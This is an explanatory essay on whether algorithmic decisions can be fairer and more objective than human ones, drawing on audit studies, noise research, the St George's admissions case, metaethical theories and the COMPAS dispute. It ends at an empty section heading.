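# Whether AI decisions can be fairer and more objective than human ones, and what the attempt costs

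## How people and machines make decisions about people

Employers decide whom to interview, judges decide who waits in jail for trial, welfare offices decide whose claims to investigate, and universities decide whom to admit. Until recently, a person or committee made nearly all of these decisions after reading a file or meeting the individual. Organisations now hand part of the work to algorithms. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing something, and can usually be thought of as a computer program. In some programs, a human expert has written every rule. Most current systems instead use machine learning, in which a program searches a large set of past cases for patterns that go with some outcome. These patterns make up a model, which is used to predict the same outcome in new cases.

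A model may decide alone, as a spam filter does, or recommend a decision that an official accepts or overrules. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, discusses both together because many of their risks are similar. Officials who lack the time or context to check a recommendation tend to approve it, a habit known as automation bias.

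Such systems are attractive because a program applies the same rule to everybody, whatever the weather or time of day. But the past cases a model learns from are often records of what people decided, so the model may have the same flaws as those decisions.

### One application, read twice

A recruiter reading the CV of a hypothetical applicant for a customer-services job sees six years of experience, a relevant certificate and an eight-month gap in employment. Psychologists use the lens model to describe how the recruiter reaches a verdict, and *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) uses it as its framework. In this model, the recruiter gives each of these cues some weight and combines them into a judgement about how the applicant will do in the job. The weights vary between candidates, so the same gap may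 count heavily against one and hardly at all against the next.

A trained model takes the CV through a fixed sequence. Someone first turns the document into *features*, items that a computer can process, such as six years of experience, one certificate and one long gap. Each past case has the same features and a *label*, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict, which might be a supervisor's rating of an earlier recruit after a year. Training adjusts the weight given to each feature to bring the computed scores as close as possible to the labels. Suppose the resulting rule starts everyone at 40 points, adds 3 for each year of experience and 10 for a certificate, and subtracts 8 for a long gap. The applicant's *score* is then 40 + 18 + 10 − 8 = 60. The employer has set the *threshold*, the score above which a prediction triggers a decision, at 55, so the applicant gets an interview.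 Many real models have far more features and no rule that a person could read this way, but they follow the same sequence.

People make choices throughout the process, and the choice of label deserves particular suspicion. No file records whether somebody is a good employee, so the employer has to pick a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what it cares about. Zuiderveen Borgesius shows how a proxy that looks harmless can disadvantage a group. Suppose a company equates good employees with punctual ones. Poorer staff may live further out and arrive late more often because of traffic or bad public transport. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, a model that predicts punctuality will give them lower scores even where they do the job better. Features can also act as proxies. For example, a surname may reveal an applicant's origin in a file that never mentions it. A label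 that is itself a human opinion, such as a supervisor's rating, may suffer from label bias, a systematic gap between record and truth that differs by group.

### Bias and noise

Suppose five assessors score the same file out of 100, and it deserves 70. They give it 56, 60, 62, 64 and 68. The average is 62, which is 8 points too low. This shared error is *bias*. The assessors also disagree with one another, and this unwanted variation between judgements of the same case is *noise*. If the pass mark is 61, whether the applicant passes depends on which assessor scores the file.

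The mean squared error is the sum of the squared bias and the squared noise. The squared distances of the five assessors' scores from the true 70 average (196 + 100 + 64 + 36 + 4) / 5 = 80. The squared bias is 8² = 64. The squared noise, which is the mean squared distance of the scores from their own average, is 16, and 64 + 16 = 80. A formula that gave this file 62 every time would remove the noise but leave all of the bias.

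In arguments about fairness, "bias" usually has the narrower meaning of an error that depends on the group a person belongs to. If assessors mark everyone 8 points too low, the ranking of candidates stays the same, but if they do this only to applicants with foreign names, they change who gets in. Noise is easier to measure than bias because an organisation can simply give the same file to several people and compare their answers. It can detect bias only if it knows the right answer or can make a comparison in which only one thing changes.

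### Counting the errors

Errors in yes-or-no decisions can be counted. In a hypothetical group of 100 people awaiting trial, the police would rearrest 20 if the court released everyone. A model flags 24 of the 100 as likely to be rearrested.

| | Rearrested if released | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 68 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose a model assesses 100 people, 20 of whom have the trait it is meant to detect. The *base rate*, the share of the group with the trait, is 20 per cent. The model flags 24 people, 12 of them wrongly, and misses 8 who have the trait. The 12 are *false positives* and the 8 are *false negatives*. The 12 false positives are 15 per cent of the 80 people without the trait, which is the *false positive rate*, and 50 per cent of the 24 people flagged, which is the *false discovery rate*. A defender of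 the model will quote the first figure and a critic the second, and both are correct. A higher threshold for flagging people would reduce false positives but increase false negatives. When two groups have different base rates, fairness measures based on these error rates can conflict.

In law, *disparate treatment* means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral-looking rule burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, as the punctuality rule might.

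### How well people do it

A model's errors should be judged against an alternative, usually the *human baseline*, which is the set of decisions that the people now in charge make on the same cases. That comparison requires knowing how good those decisions are.

An *audit study* is an experiment that changes only a group signal, such as a name, and measures whether the decision changes. Early labour-market versions sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews. Critics objected that no two actors are identical, and that the actors knew the study's purpose and could influence the result. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided both problems in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) by using invented CVs. In 2001 and 2002 they sent 4,870 of them in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually two stronger and two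 weaker CVs for each advertisement. They randomly gave one CV of each quality a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively African-American one. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and surveyed people on the street in Chicago to check that they associated each name with the intended race.

CVs with White names received callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time, or about once in every 10 applications, and CVs with African-American names 6.45 per cent of the time, or about once in every 15. By the study's estimate, a White name increased callbacks by as much as eight more years of experience did. A stronger CV raised the callback rate from 8.50 to 10.79 per cent for White names, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 per cent for African-American names, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. Employers who advertised themselves as "Equal Opportunity Employers" treated the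 names no more equally than other employers did.

A rejected applicant could hardly have noticed the discrimination, because no single refusal proves it and the pattern appears only across hundreds of employers. For 83 per cent of the advertisements, the employer called nobody back. Of the 220 employers who did call someone, 111 favoured the White applicants, 46 favoured the African-American applicants and 63 treated them alike.

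Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge the limits of their design. They measured callbacks rather than job offers, used distinctive names as an imperfect proxy for race, and covered only jobs advertised in newspapers. The data are also about 25 years old. They are strong evidence that human screeners can discriminate on a name alone, but weaker evidence of how much they do so today.

Human judgements are also noisy, meaning that they vary when they should agree. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein collected the evidence in their book *Noise* (2021). Sibony explains their main tool, the noise audit, in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. It gives many professionals the same problem and measures how far their answers differ. At one investment firm, analysts who valued the same company from the same accounts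 differed by 44 per cent on average. At an insurance company, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference was 55 per cent between underwriters who priced identical policies and 43 per cent between adjusters who settled identical claims. Kahneman recalled in Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds* that the insurance result prompted the book. When the three asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10 per cent.

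Judges also vary in the sentences they give. In an experiment that Kahneman described to the bank UBS, 208 US federal judges considered the same case. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by four years on average. Even leaving prejudice aside, a defendant's sentence in such a case depends heavily on which judge they happen to get.

### Experts against formulas

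A formula has no noise of this kind, since the same inputs always give the same output. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, asked whether formulas are also more accurate than people in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and researchers have been testing the question ever since. In the clinical method, a person thinks the information over, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure, such as an equation, produces the conclusion. Grove and Meehl compared the two across 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found the mechanical method almost always as good or better.

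*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that mechanical methods were on average about 10 per cent more accurate than experts in studies of human health and behaviour. Depending on the analysis, the formula clearly won in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and the experts in 6 to 16 per cent. There was little difference in roughly half, so many of the results counted as "as good or better" are draws. How experienced the experts were made no difference to these results, and they did relatively worse when they had interview material. According to a passage reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, clinicians won in no more than 5 per cent of the 136 studies. The range of 6 to 16 per cent is the safer figure, and even on that range the experts won much less often than the formula.

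The most direct evidence on hiring and admissions comes from Kuncel and colleagues, who pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. They measured accuracy by the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. For job performance, the correlation was .44 for formulas and .28 for experts, although the experts knew the jobs and often had more information than the formulas used. For students' grades, the figures were .58 and .48. For other academic outcomes, such as completing a degree, they were nearly equal at .47 and .46, and under the strictest statistical correction the formulas' advantage disappeared on two of the outcomes. These averages show that formulas were more accurate on average, but not whether they were fairer, which also depends on how the errors fall on different groups.

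Kuncel and colleagues argue that this advantage arises because people are good at gathering information but poor at combining it. People change the weight they give each piece of information from case to case, without any gain in insight. Researchers studying the lens model had found earlier that a model that mechanically applies an expert's estimated average weights predicts better than the expert does. The model removes the expert's day-to-day inconsistency but keeps the general policy, including any prejudice in it.

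### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the first sorting of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save labour and also hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors, so that every candidate would face the same evaluation. The first sorting mattered because it removed three-quarters of the applicants, and about 70 per cent of those who reached an interview received an offer. Franglen studied how the selectors chose and adjusted the program until, in 1979, its gradings matched theirs 90 to 95 per cent of the time. By 1982 it did all the initial screening.

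The application form had no question about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. A non-European name could carry a 15-point penalty, and women were penalized three points on average. When some staff noticed the odd rules in an internal review, Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would have only marginal effects. In December 1986 two senior lecturers took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced the Race Relations Act. The Commission published its findings on 25 February 1988. The school accepted the allegations as proven, according to a minister's written answer in Hansard, *St. George's medical school* (1988). As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or origin. The school later offered places to three people it had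 turned down.

Zuiderveen Borgesius describes the program as trained on old admission files. The account closest to the events is *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988), reprinted by the AI Incident Database. It describes a program that Franglen wrote to match the selectors. Applicants would have fared the same under either account. The editorial describes the program as "merely reflecting that already in the system".

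The program did, however, put the prejudice in writing, so the commission could see how many points applicants lost because of their names. No one could have done that with the selectors' impressions. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools, with non-European names making up 12 per cent of its students, against 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found that more worrying than reassuring, because it raised the question of what was happening at the other schools. Franglen had wanted to make admissions fairer, but he made them more consistent instead. Could a program that started from the same selectors' decisions have treated the applicants better than the selectors did?

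## What it means to exceed a human standard

Whether a program could have treated the applicants to St George's better than the selectors did depends partly on the standard of comparison, because a system can easily meet one standard and fail another. Someone who calls a machine "fairer than humans" may mean that it is fairer than the typical current official, fairer than the best official or the officials' consensus, closer to the ideals that officials profess but fail to meet, or better than any ideal of fairness that humans hold.

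### One employer, four comparisons

Suppose 100 people with local names and 100 with foreign names apply to an employer, and all 200 are equally qualified. The employer's written policy is to ignore origin when choosing. The table shows how many people each decision-maker would invite to an interview.

| Decision-maker | Local names invited | Foreign names invited | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical recruiter | 60 | 45 | 15 |
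| Three typical recruiters, by majority vote | 65 | 43 | 22 |
| Best recruiter | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Model | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Anyone who followed the written policy | Equal | Equal | 0 |

The model easily beats the typical recruiter, who is the human baseline here, but loses to the best recruiter. It also beats the panel, which does worse than its own members. If the three recruiters judge independently, the chance that at least two of them invite a given applicant with a local name is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65 per cent. For a foreign name it is 0.45³ + 3 × 0.45² × 0.55, or about 43 per cent. Voting removes some of the noise in the recruiters' decisions, so their shared bias has more effect on the result.

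The model still falls 6 points short of the written policy. If engineers closed that gap, the model would meet the policy in full, which no recruiter manages, but some people would still call it unfair. People turned away by earlier employers have had less chance to gain experience, so one critic might want the employer to allow for that. Another might prefer a lottery among everyone able to do the job. These ideals conflict, so no model could satisfy them all. It could exceed them only by acting on a better ideal than any of these.

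When consensus is the standard, every disagreement also counts against the machine, so it can equal human experts but never surpass them. Meier, whose team of engineers and ethicists built an advisory system for clinical ethics, calls its early results promising because its recommendations do not deviate much from those of human ethicists. Franglen judged his admissions program the same way, and a perfect score would have meant reproducing all of the selectors' prejudice.

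People's own ideals are a more demanding standard than their actual behaviour. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) collects evidence that people often fail to live up to them. For example, outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which cause more illness and death, did not. Racist intuitions often distort the judgements even of people committed to equality. The self-described "Equal Opportunity Employers" in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment also fell short of their stated ideal.

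### The argument that every standard is human

A sceptic may object that nothing could be fairer than humans, because fairness is a human idea. Set out premise by premise, the argument is:

1. To call one decision fairer than another is to measure both against a standard of fairness.
2. Every standard of fairness that anyone can apply comes from humans.
3. Nothing can do better by a standard than the beings who created it.
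4. Therefore nothing can be fairer than humans.

Premise 3 is false. People invented long division, and a pocket calculator makes fewer mistakes at it than they do. The argument seems plausible because "humans" refers both to the people who set a norm and to the people who try to follow it. People can accept a norm that none of them fully meets. If all the recruiters agree that names should not matter but all let names influence their decisions, a machine could do better than every one of them by their own standard.

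The sceptic can reply that people still have to check whether the machine meets the norm, and that they have the same prejudices as everybody else. For some norms this is a minor problem. A prejudiced researcher who ran an audit study and counted the callbacks honestly would get the same number as an unprejudiced one. But counting can't establish which applicant is the most deserving. In their textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) point out that human judgement is inescapable when a model's target has no objective ground truth.

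A weaker claim may still be true, that no machine could be fairer than the best standard humans can hold. That depends on where moral standards get their authority, which is a question for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and what could make them true.

### What four theories imply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realism as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Many realists add that these facts do not depend on what anybody thinks. If they are right, every human ideal of fairness could be mistaken, and a machine could in principle come closer to the truth than any of them. Realism also makes sense of the idea that abolishing slavery was progress and not just a change of taste.

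Critics of moral realism point to deep moral disagreement and to evolution. If moral beliefs evolved because they helped people cooperate and survive, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they also matched independent moral facts. Realists answer that evolution also shaped the abilities people use in physics and mathematics, and that people have good reason to trust those abilities. Even if the realists are right, a machine that went beyond human ideals would be hard to recognise. A model trained on human moral judgements would start with the same distortions, and people could check its verdicts only against their own judgements.

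*Ideal observer theory* gives a machine a clearer target. The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in a 1952 article that to call an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Later writers usually take that reaction to be approval. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture all of them at once. It is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise a normal human being. Firth accepted that any plausible account of such an observer would be "a partial description of God".

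Computers could have several traits of Firth's ideal observer to a greater degree than people do. But the theory depends on how the observer reacts, and Firth meant the reaction of an otherwise normal person. A machine that had all the facts but no reactions of its own would have to get the reactions from humans.

Critics also ask how limited people could know what an omniscient ideal observer would approve of. Kawall, in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006), replies that people can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation themselves. Well-informed people of good character can usually predict the ideal observer's reactions too, and the theory doesn't require them to imagine omniscience each time they make a decision. By the same reasoning, a machine could predict those reactions well without being an ideal observer itself.

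In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe argues that Firth made the ideal observer too remote from human life, and builds a more modest one from Adam Smith's idea of the impartial spectator. People learn to see themselves through the eyes of others. They then notice that real onlookers are often misinformed or self-interested, and imagine one who is neither. At first this spectator may only apply a society's existing standards evenly, and in a slaveholding society "all concerned" may mean all the slaveholders. Once people count everyone an action affects, the spectator condemns slavery. On this account, people can use a standard made entirely from human experience to judge the society that produced it, so existing human practice is open to criticism even if premise 2 of the sceptic's argument is true.

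Constructivists deny that moral truths exist independently of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) explains. In the best-known version, by the political philosopher John Rawls, imagined parties choose principles of justice without knowing what position they will occupy in society. Rawls wrote in 1980 that apart from this procedure "there are no moral facts", a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*. On this view, a machine could not discover a fairer principle than the one the parties would choose. It might still work out their choice more accurately than philosophers have, or follow it more faithfully than officials do.

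Metaethical relativists hold that the truth of a moral judgement depends on the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. Suppose one country accepts family connections as a fair reason to hire somebody and another rejects them. A model that ignores connections is then fairer than human recruiters by the second country's standards and less fair by the first's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), relativists also differ over whether the standards of the person judging or the person judged are the ones that count. In either case, a machine could apply a group's norms better than its members do, but its ideals could not be better than theirs in any absolute sense. Many critics think this concedes too much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* gives their most serious objection, that slavery would be just by the norms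 of a slave society.

All four theories therefore allow that a machine could meet officials' ideals better than the officials do. They disagree about whether it could improve on the ideals themselves, and nobody has a way to test that. For an employer, the most demanding test anyone can carry out is to compare the machine's decisions with the ideals the employer professes.

### An artificial moral advisor

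Giubilini and Savulescu propose software to help people meet their own ideals. The user states moral criteria, or answers questions that the software uses to derive a set of rules. The software gathers the relevant facts, ranks the options by how well they satisfy the criteria, and recommends one. A user who cares about animal welfare could ask it to find a restaurant that serves no meat from intensive farms. Health officials facing an outbreak could ask for the most effective policy that also respects privacy and autonomy as far as possible.

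The advisor would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, like Firth's observer. Unlike the observer, it would take its values from the user, so its advice would always have the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". It would also need those values to decide which facts to collect, whereas Firth's observer knows all the facts.

Some of the advice would be hard to accept. A utilitarian, who believes in doing whatever produces the most well-being overall, might learn that she should give most of her income to charity. Giubilini and Savulescu see this as an advantage, because it would prompt her to adjust her principles or her intuitions until they fit together. They admit that this only partly answers the worry that users would check the advice against the same principles that produced it.

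A user with bad principles is a more serious problem, since the advisor would work as well for a psychopath as for a saint. Giubilini and Savulescu propose that a panel of moral experts build in basic filters so that the software never recommends, for example, killing or stealing. They accept that this would make it unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified. The software would also follow the user's values only within limits set by the experts. Few people would object to a filter against murder, but for a filter on fair hiring, the experts would have to decide whether an employer should make allowances for past exclusion, on which reasonable people disagree.

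Other critics say that the proposal neglects emotion, which many philosophers and psychologists consider essential to morality. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that emotions are useful as shortcuts for reasoning and as signals that something matters morally, and that software could serve both functions with less bias. They concede that it could not replace the user's own approval or disapproval. Emotions also move people to act on their judgements. For this function, Giubilini and Savulescu suggest adding sensors that warn users when, for example, low blood sugar may be making them aggressive.

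Their argument is philosophical, and they do not test such an advisor. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) apply a similar idea to the allocation of kidneys for transplant, which institutions decide on behalf of many people. They propose building human morality into AI by combining a top-down approach, which starts from principles, with a bottom-up approach, which learns from examples. An institution that used this method would still have to decide whose morality to build in.

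### "Compared with what?"

An employer usually has to choose between a model and its existing recruiters, so defenders of algorithms answer complaints of bias by asking, "Compared with what?" In the hiring example, the model would invite nine more of every 100 qualified applicants with foreign names than the typical recruiter does. An employer that rejects the model over its 6-point gap keeps a 15-point gap, which leaves those applicants worse off. Defenders give a similar answer to the complaint that models are opaque, since nobody can directly observe how a recruiter decides either. The argument applies equally to bail or welfare decisions, and it has some support from evidence that formulas usually predict at least as well as experts.

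Barocas and colleagues think a model that gives no reasons should be compared with a procedure that requires them, rather than with one person's judgment. Organisations seldom let one person decide about hiring, credit or admissions as they see fit. They use bureaucracies, with formal rules, defined roles and often a chance to challenge the result, partly because individuals are inconsistent. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, whom they quote, argues that institutions require reasons because human decision-makers are inscrutable and prone to error.

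A consistent rule can still be senseless. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes treats like cases alike, but has no good reason for the choice. Automation can also leave out facts that matter. One system for deciding who qualified for a state-provided caregiver had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded that an amputee had none because of the amputation.

Even a gain in accuracy may not justify a decision to the people harmed by its errors. Barocas and colleagues give the example of models that predict child abuse. Researchers often measure such models by the chance that they rank a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Typical models in use score between 0.7 and 0.8, which leaves many false positives and false negatives. If the authorities separate a family because of a false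 positive, it is "cold comfort" to the family that no better prediction was possible.

For decisions with serious consequences, Barocas and colleagues want organisations to explain how the predicted outcome relates to goals that everyone affected can agree on, to validate the system's accuracy in use, and to give people some form of recourse. They ask less of a system that detects credit card fraud, because the bank bears most of the cost of its mistakes.

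These are good reasons not to adopt a model just because it beats a bad baseline, but they do not justify keeping the baseline. A hiring procedure with a 15-point gap also has a weak claim to legitimacy, even if it formally allows appeals, especially when rejected applicants cannot tell that their names counted against them. It is still right to ask what the model is being compared with, but the comparison should include more than the current recruiters. The employer could hide names from its recruiters, which might close the gap more cheaply than a model would. It could also adopt the model and add explanations and a human review of disputed cases. Barocas and colleagues observe that decision-makers are often reluctant to add such protections because the protections reduce the savings expected from automation.

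## What objectivity means, and whether a machine can have it

Employers that prefer a model to their recruiters often say that the model is more objective. The public is divided on this. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, cited in Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), 40 per cent of respondents thought that computer programs could decide without human bias, and 58 per cent thought that programs would always reflect that bias.

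The two groups may have meant different things, because "objective" has several meanings. Douglas, in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2004), finds that these meanings have one element in common, an endorsement along the lines of "I endorse this and you should too". An employer that calls its hiring model objective is asking applicants to trust it, and they can reasonably ask why they should.

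### Eight senses of the word

The most ambitious sense of objectivity comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. He argues that people become more objective as they form a picture of the world that depends less on their own position in it. No trained model offers a view from nowhere, because somebody chose which records to keep and which answer to predict. In the St George's program, all the standards for judging applicants came from a handful of selectors.

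Douglas leaves out any sense of objectivity that requires knowledge to be independent of all human knowers, because nobody can check for it. She keeps eight senses that people can check for, each a matter of degree, and sorts them by what a person would have to examine.

| What to examine | Sense | A result is more objective if |
|---|---|---|
| Dealings with the world | Manipulable | people can use it reliably to do other things |
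| Dealings with the world | Convergent | independent methods lead to it |
| One person's reasoning | Detached | the person did not let wishes replace evidence |
| One person's reasoning | Value-free | the person kept all values out of the reasoning |
| One person's reasoning | Value-neutral | the person took a balanced position among competing values |
| A group's procedures | Procedural | anyone who follows the procedure gets the same result |
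| A group's procedures | Concordant | competent observers agree on it |
| A group's procedures | Interactive | it survives discussion among people who look for faults in it |

A result can be objective in one sense and not in another. For example, a researcher with no stake in the outcome may still trust a faulty instrument, and a group can agree because everyone in it sees the same illusion.

Machines do best on procedural objectivity. Everyone who marks a multiple-choice test with the same key gets the same score, as does everyone who runs an ordinary scoring model on the same file. Franglen's admissions program was procedurally objective even though it deducted 15 points for a non-European name. Douglas quotes the philosopher Arthur Fine, who wrote, "Bias and the impersonal are quite happy companions." A fixed procedure removes the judgement of the person who applies it, but it still reflects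 the values of whoever chose the inputs and the threshold.

Galison, in *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*, describes how eighteenth-century naturalists used their judgement to correct drawings for scientific atlases, so that a picture of a clover showed the ideal plant and not one that a caterpillar had chewed. As the number of scientists grew, their versions of the ideal began to contradict one another. From around the 1830s many tried to keep their own will out of their images. They pressed leaves in ink, or reproduced the view through a microscope along with discolouration that they knew came from the lens. Galison and his fellow historian Lorraine Daston call this mechanical objectivity. It made some images less clear, and medical students who had learned from an artist's drawing of a dissected corpse now got a blurred black-and-white photograph.

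From the 1930s, scientists gave some of the work back to trained experts, who could sort the spectra of stars or read recordings of brain activity better than any fixed rule then available. Galison offers this history as a warning to "algorists", his name for people who distrust human judgement and expect algorithms to replace it in matters such as sentencing. He considers mechanical objectivity one scientific virtue among several, and thinks that pursuing it sometimes means giving up too much. The contrast between rules and trained judgement is less sharp today than in his examples, because a model that learns from thousands of expert readings follows a fixed procedure that incorporates the experts' judgement.

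Strict rules also protect the people who apply them. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter traced how accountants, engineers and public officials came to rely on quantitative rules. Officials whose judgement the public does not trust can point to a calculation instead, so numbers are especially useful to weak institutions. A welfare office accused of favouritism, for example, could defend itself with a risk score. This explains why an institution might want a model, but it is not evidence that the model is right. Porter also observed that quantification lets people "leave out much of what is difficult or obscure", as happened with the care system that recorded no foot problems for an amputee.

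A scoring model is also detached in one respect, because it has no personal ties to the applicants and nothing to gain from the result, although the people who build and sell it may want it to look good. In experiments that tested a related ability, AI judges could follow the law and ignore sympathy.

Whether a model is right about the world is a separate matter. Douglas gives the example of a birdwatcher who is surer of a species when colouring and song both point to it, because the two clues are independent. A risk model's scores might match both later arrests and later convictions, but these records are not independent. Both begin with a police officer's decision to arrest someone, so heavier policing of one district would distort both in the same direction. A survey in which people reported their own offences would be a more independent check. If courts elsewhere could then use the scores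 reliably for other purposes, the scores would gain some manipulable objectivity, which electrons have because physicists can use them to make images of other things.

Agreement is also weak evidence when the parties share a bias, as the panel of three recruiters did. The philosopher Helen Longino argued in 1990 that objectivity in science takes more than agreement. It comes from criticism, which needs recognised outlets, shared standards, a community that responds to it and equal intellectual authority among its members. Sandra Harding, another philosopher, calls for "strong objectivity", in which researchers start from the lives of people left out of the dominant view and examine their own social position as closely as their subject.

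A model cannot meet Longino's standard alone, because people have to criticise it and change it. The organisation that uses the model could meet the standard by letting outsiders, including the people the model affects, test it and by acting on what they find. A written rule helps, as the investigation at St George's showed.

### The argument that no algorithm is value-free

The value-free ideal is the view that moral and political values should play no part in reaching a factual conclusion. It allows them elsewhere, so a scientist may study malaria out of compassion and a company may build a hiring model for profit. Douglas thinks that scientists should give up the ideal. Johnson argues that no algorithm used to make decisions about real people could meet it, even if a superhuman engineer with no self-interest designed it. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

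1. Data never single out one model, so designers need further assumptions to choose among the models that fit.
2. Designers cannot justify those assumptions without appealing to moral or political values.
3. Any model can be wrong, and deciding how much evidence is enough means weighing the harms of different errors, which also takes moral values.
4. Therefore values enter the design of every such system.

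Philosophers call the problem in premise 1 underdetermination. Suppose every past recruit who did badly had a long gap in employment and no certificate, and every recruit who did well had a certificate and no gap. One model predicts failure from the gap and another from the missing certificate. Both fit the records perfectly, but they give opposite predictions for the customer-services applicant described earlier, who has both a certificate and a gap. More records might settle the choice between these two models, but other models would always fit all the records and disagree about new cases.

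Defenders of the value-free ideal accept premise 1 and reject premise 2. They say that designers can choose by *epistemic values*, qualities that are supposed to lead towards the truth. In 1977 Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, listed five: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Johnson, building on Longino, replies that even these can be political. For instance, a preference for theories consistent with accepted ones favours the status quo, including whatever is unjust in it.

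Her main example is the sleeping drug Ambien. US regulators approved it in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, although the trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism. About twenty years later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should. Many still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson argues that a single dose seemed the simple choice because researchers treated the male body as standard.

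This example is weaker than it looks. The single dose was simple but inaccurate, and accuracy is also on Kuhn's list. A researcher who cared only about predicting the drug's effects would have had reason to test women separately, which would have caught the mistake. The case does show that preferring simplicity can hide a decision about which groups it matters to get right, especially when nobody checks accuracy for each group.

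Premise 3 has a firmer basis. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer should be surer that seat-belt buckles work than that trouser-belt buckles do. Philosophers call the risk of such a mistake *inductive risk*. Brown's *Is Science Really Value Free and Objective?* gives the example of scientists who assess whether a chemical is toxic. They may certify a poison if they demand too little evidence of safety, or burden a harmless product with regulation if they demand too much.

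Suppose a court must either detain a defendant or release him. Let *p* be the probability that the police will rearrest him if he is released, *D* the harm of detaining someone they would not have rearrested, and *R* the harm of releasing someone they do rearrest. Detention then has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *D*, and release an expected harm of *p* × *R*, so detention does less expected harm only when *p* is greater than *D* / (*D* + *R*). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. If wrongful detention is four times as bad, the threshold is 80 per cent. The court may be able to use its records to help estimate *p*, but it cannot use them to decide how bad each mistake is.

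### Risk scores in court

Johnson applies her argument to COMPAS, a program that US judges use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 of the program's scores and found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Researchers then showed that several reasonable measures of fairness conflict, so choosing between them is itself a value judgement.

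Johnson thinks both sides of the dispute rely on inductive risk. Critics of COMPAS hold that a false alarm does particular harm to black defendants, whom the justice system already treats worse, and that labeling them high-risk should therefore require stronger evidence. Its defenders hold that judges would make more biased decisions without it. Each side has to compare the harms of different mistakes to make its case.

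The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the best-known reply to Rudner in 1956. He proposed that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave decisions to others. COMPAS could work this way. Its maker's guide puts assessment first in a five-step process and leaves interpretation and planning to court staff, who might use the same score to refuse bail or to offer support. In the calculation above, the program would supply *p* and the judge would supply *D* and *R*.

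Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that someone who reports a probability of 30 per cent accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 30 per cent, and could be wrong about that too. Those who side with Jeffrey deny that stating a degree of confidence means accepting anything. Johnson allows that a computer might come closer than a scientist to the ideal reasoner that Jeffrey's view requires, but she does not try to settle the point. She answers that most programs in use go beyond probabilities and sort people into classes. Risk scores also influence judges' rulings, regardless of the purpose stated in the guide.

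Jeffrey's division of labour is still worth having, because the threshold is set by a public official who is accountable for it rather than by the company that sells the program. But it does not make the program value-free, because somebody must choose what *p* is the probability of. A model that predicts any rearrest will rank defendants differently from one that predicts conviction for a violent crime, and the choice between them depends partly on which harms the court most wants to prevent.

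### What follows from underdetermination

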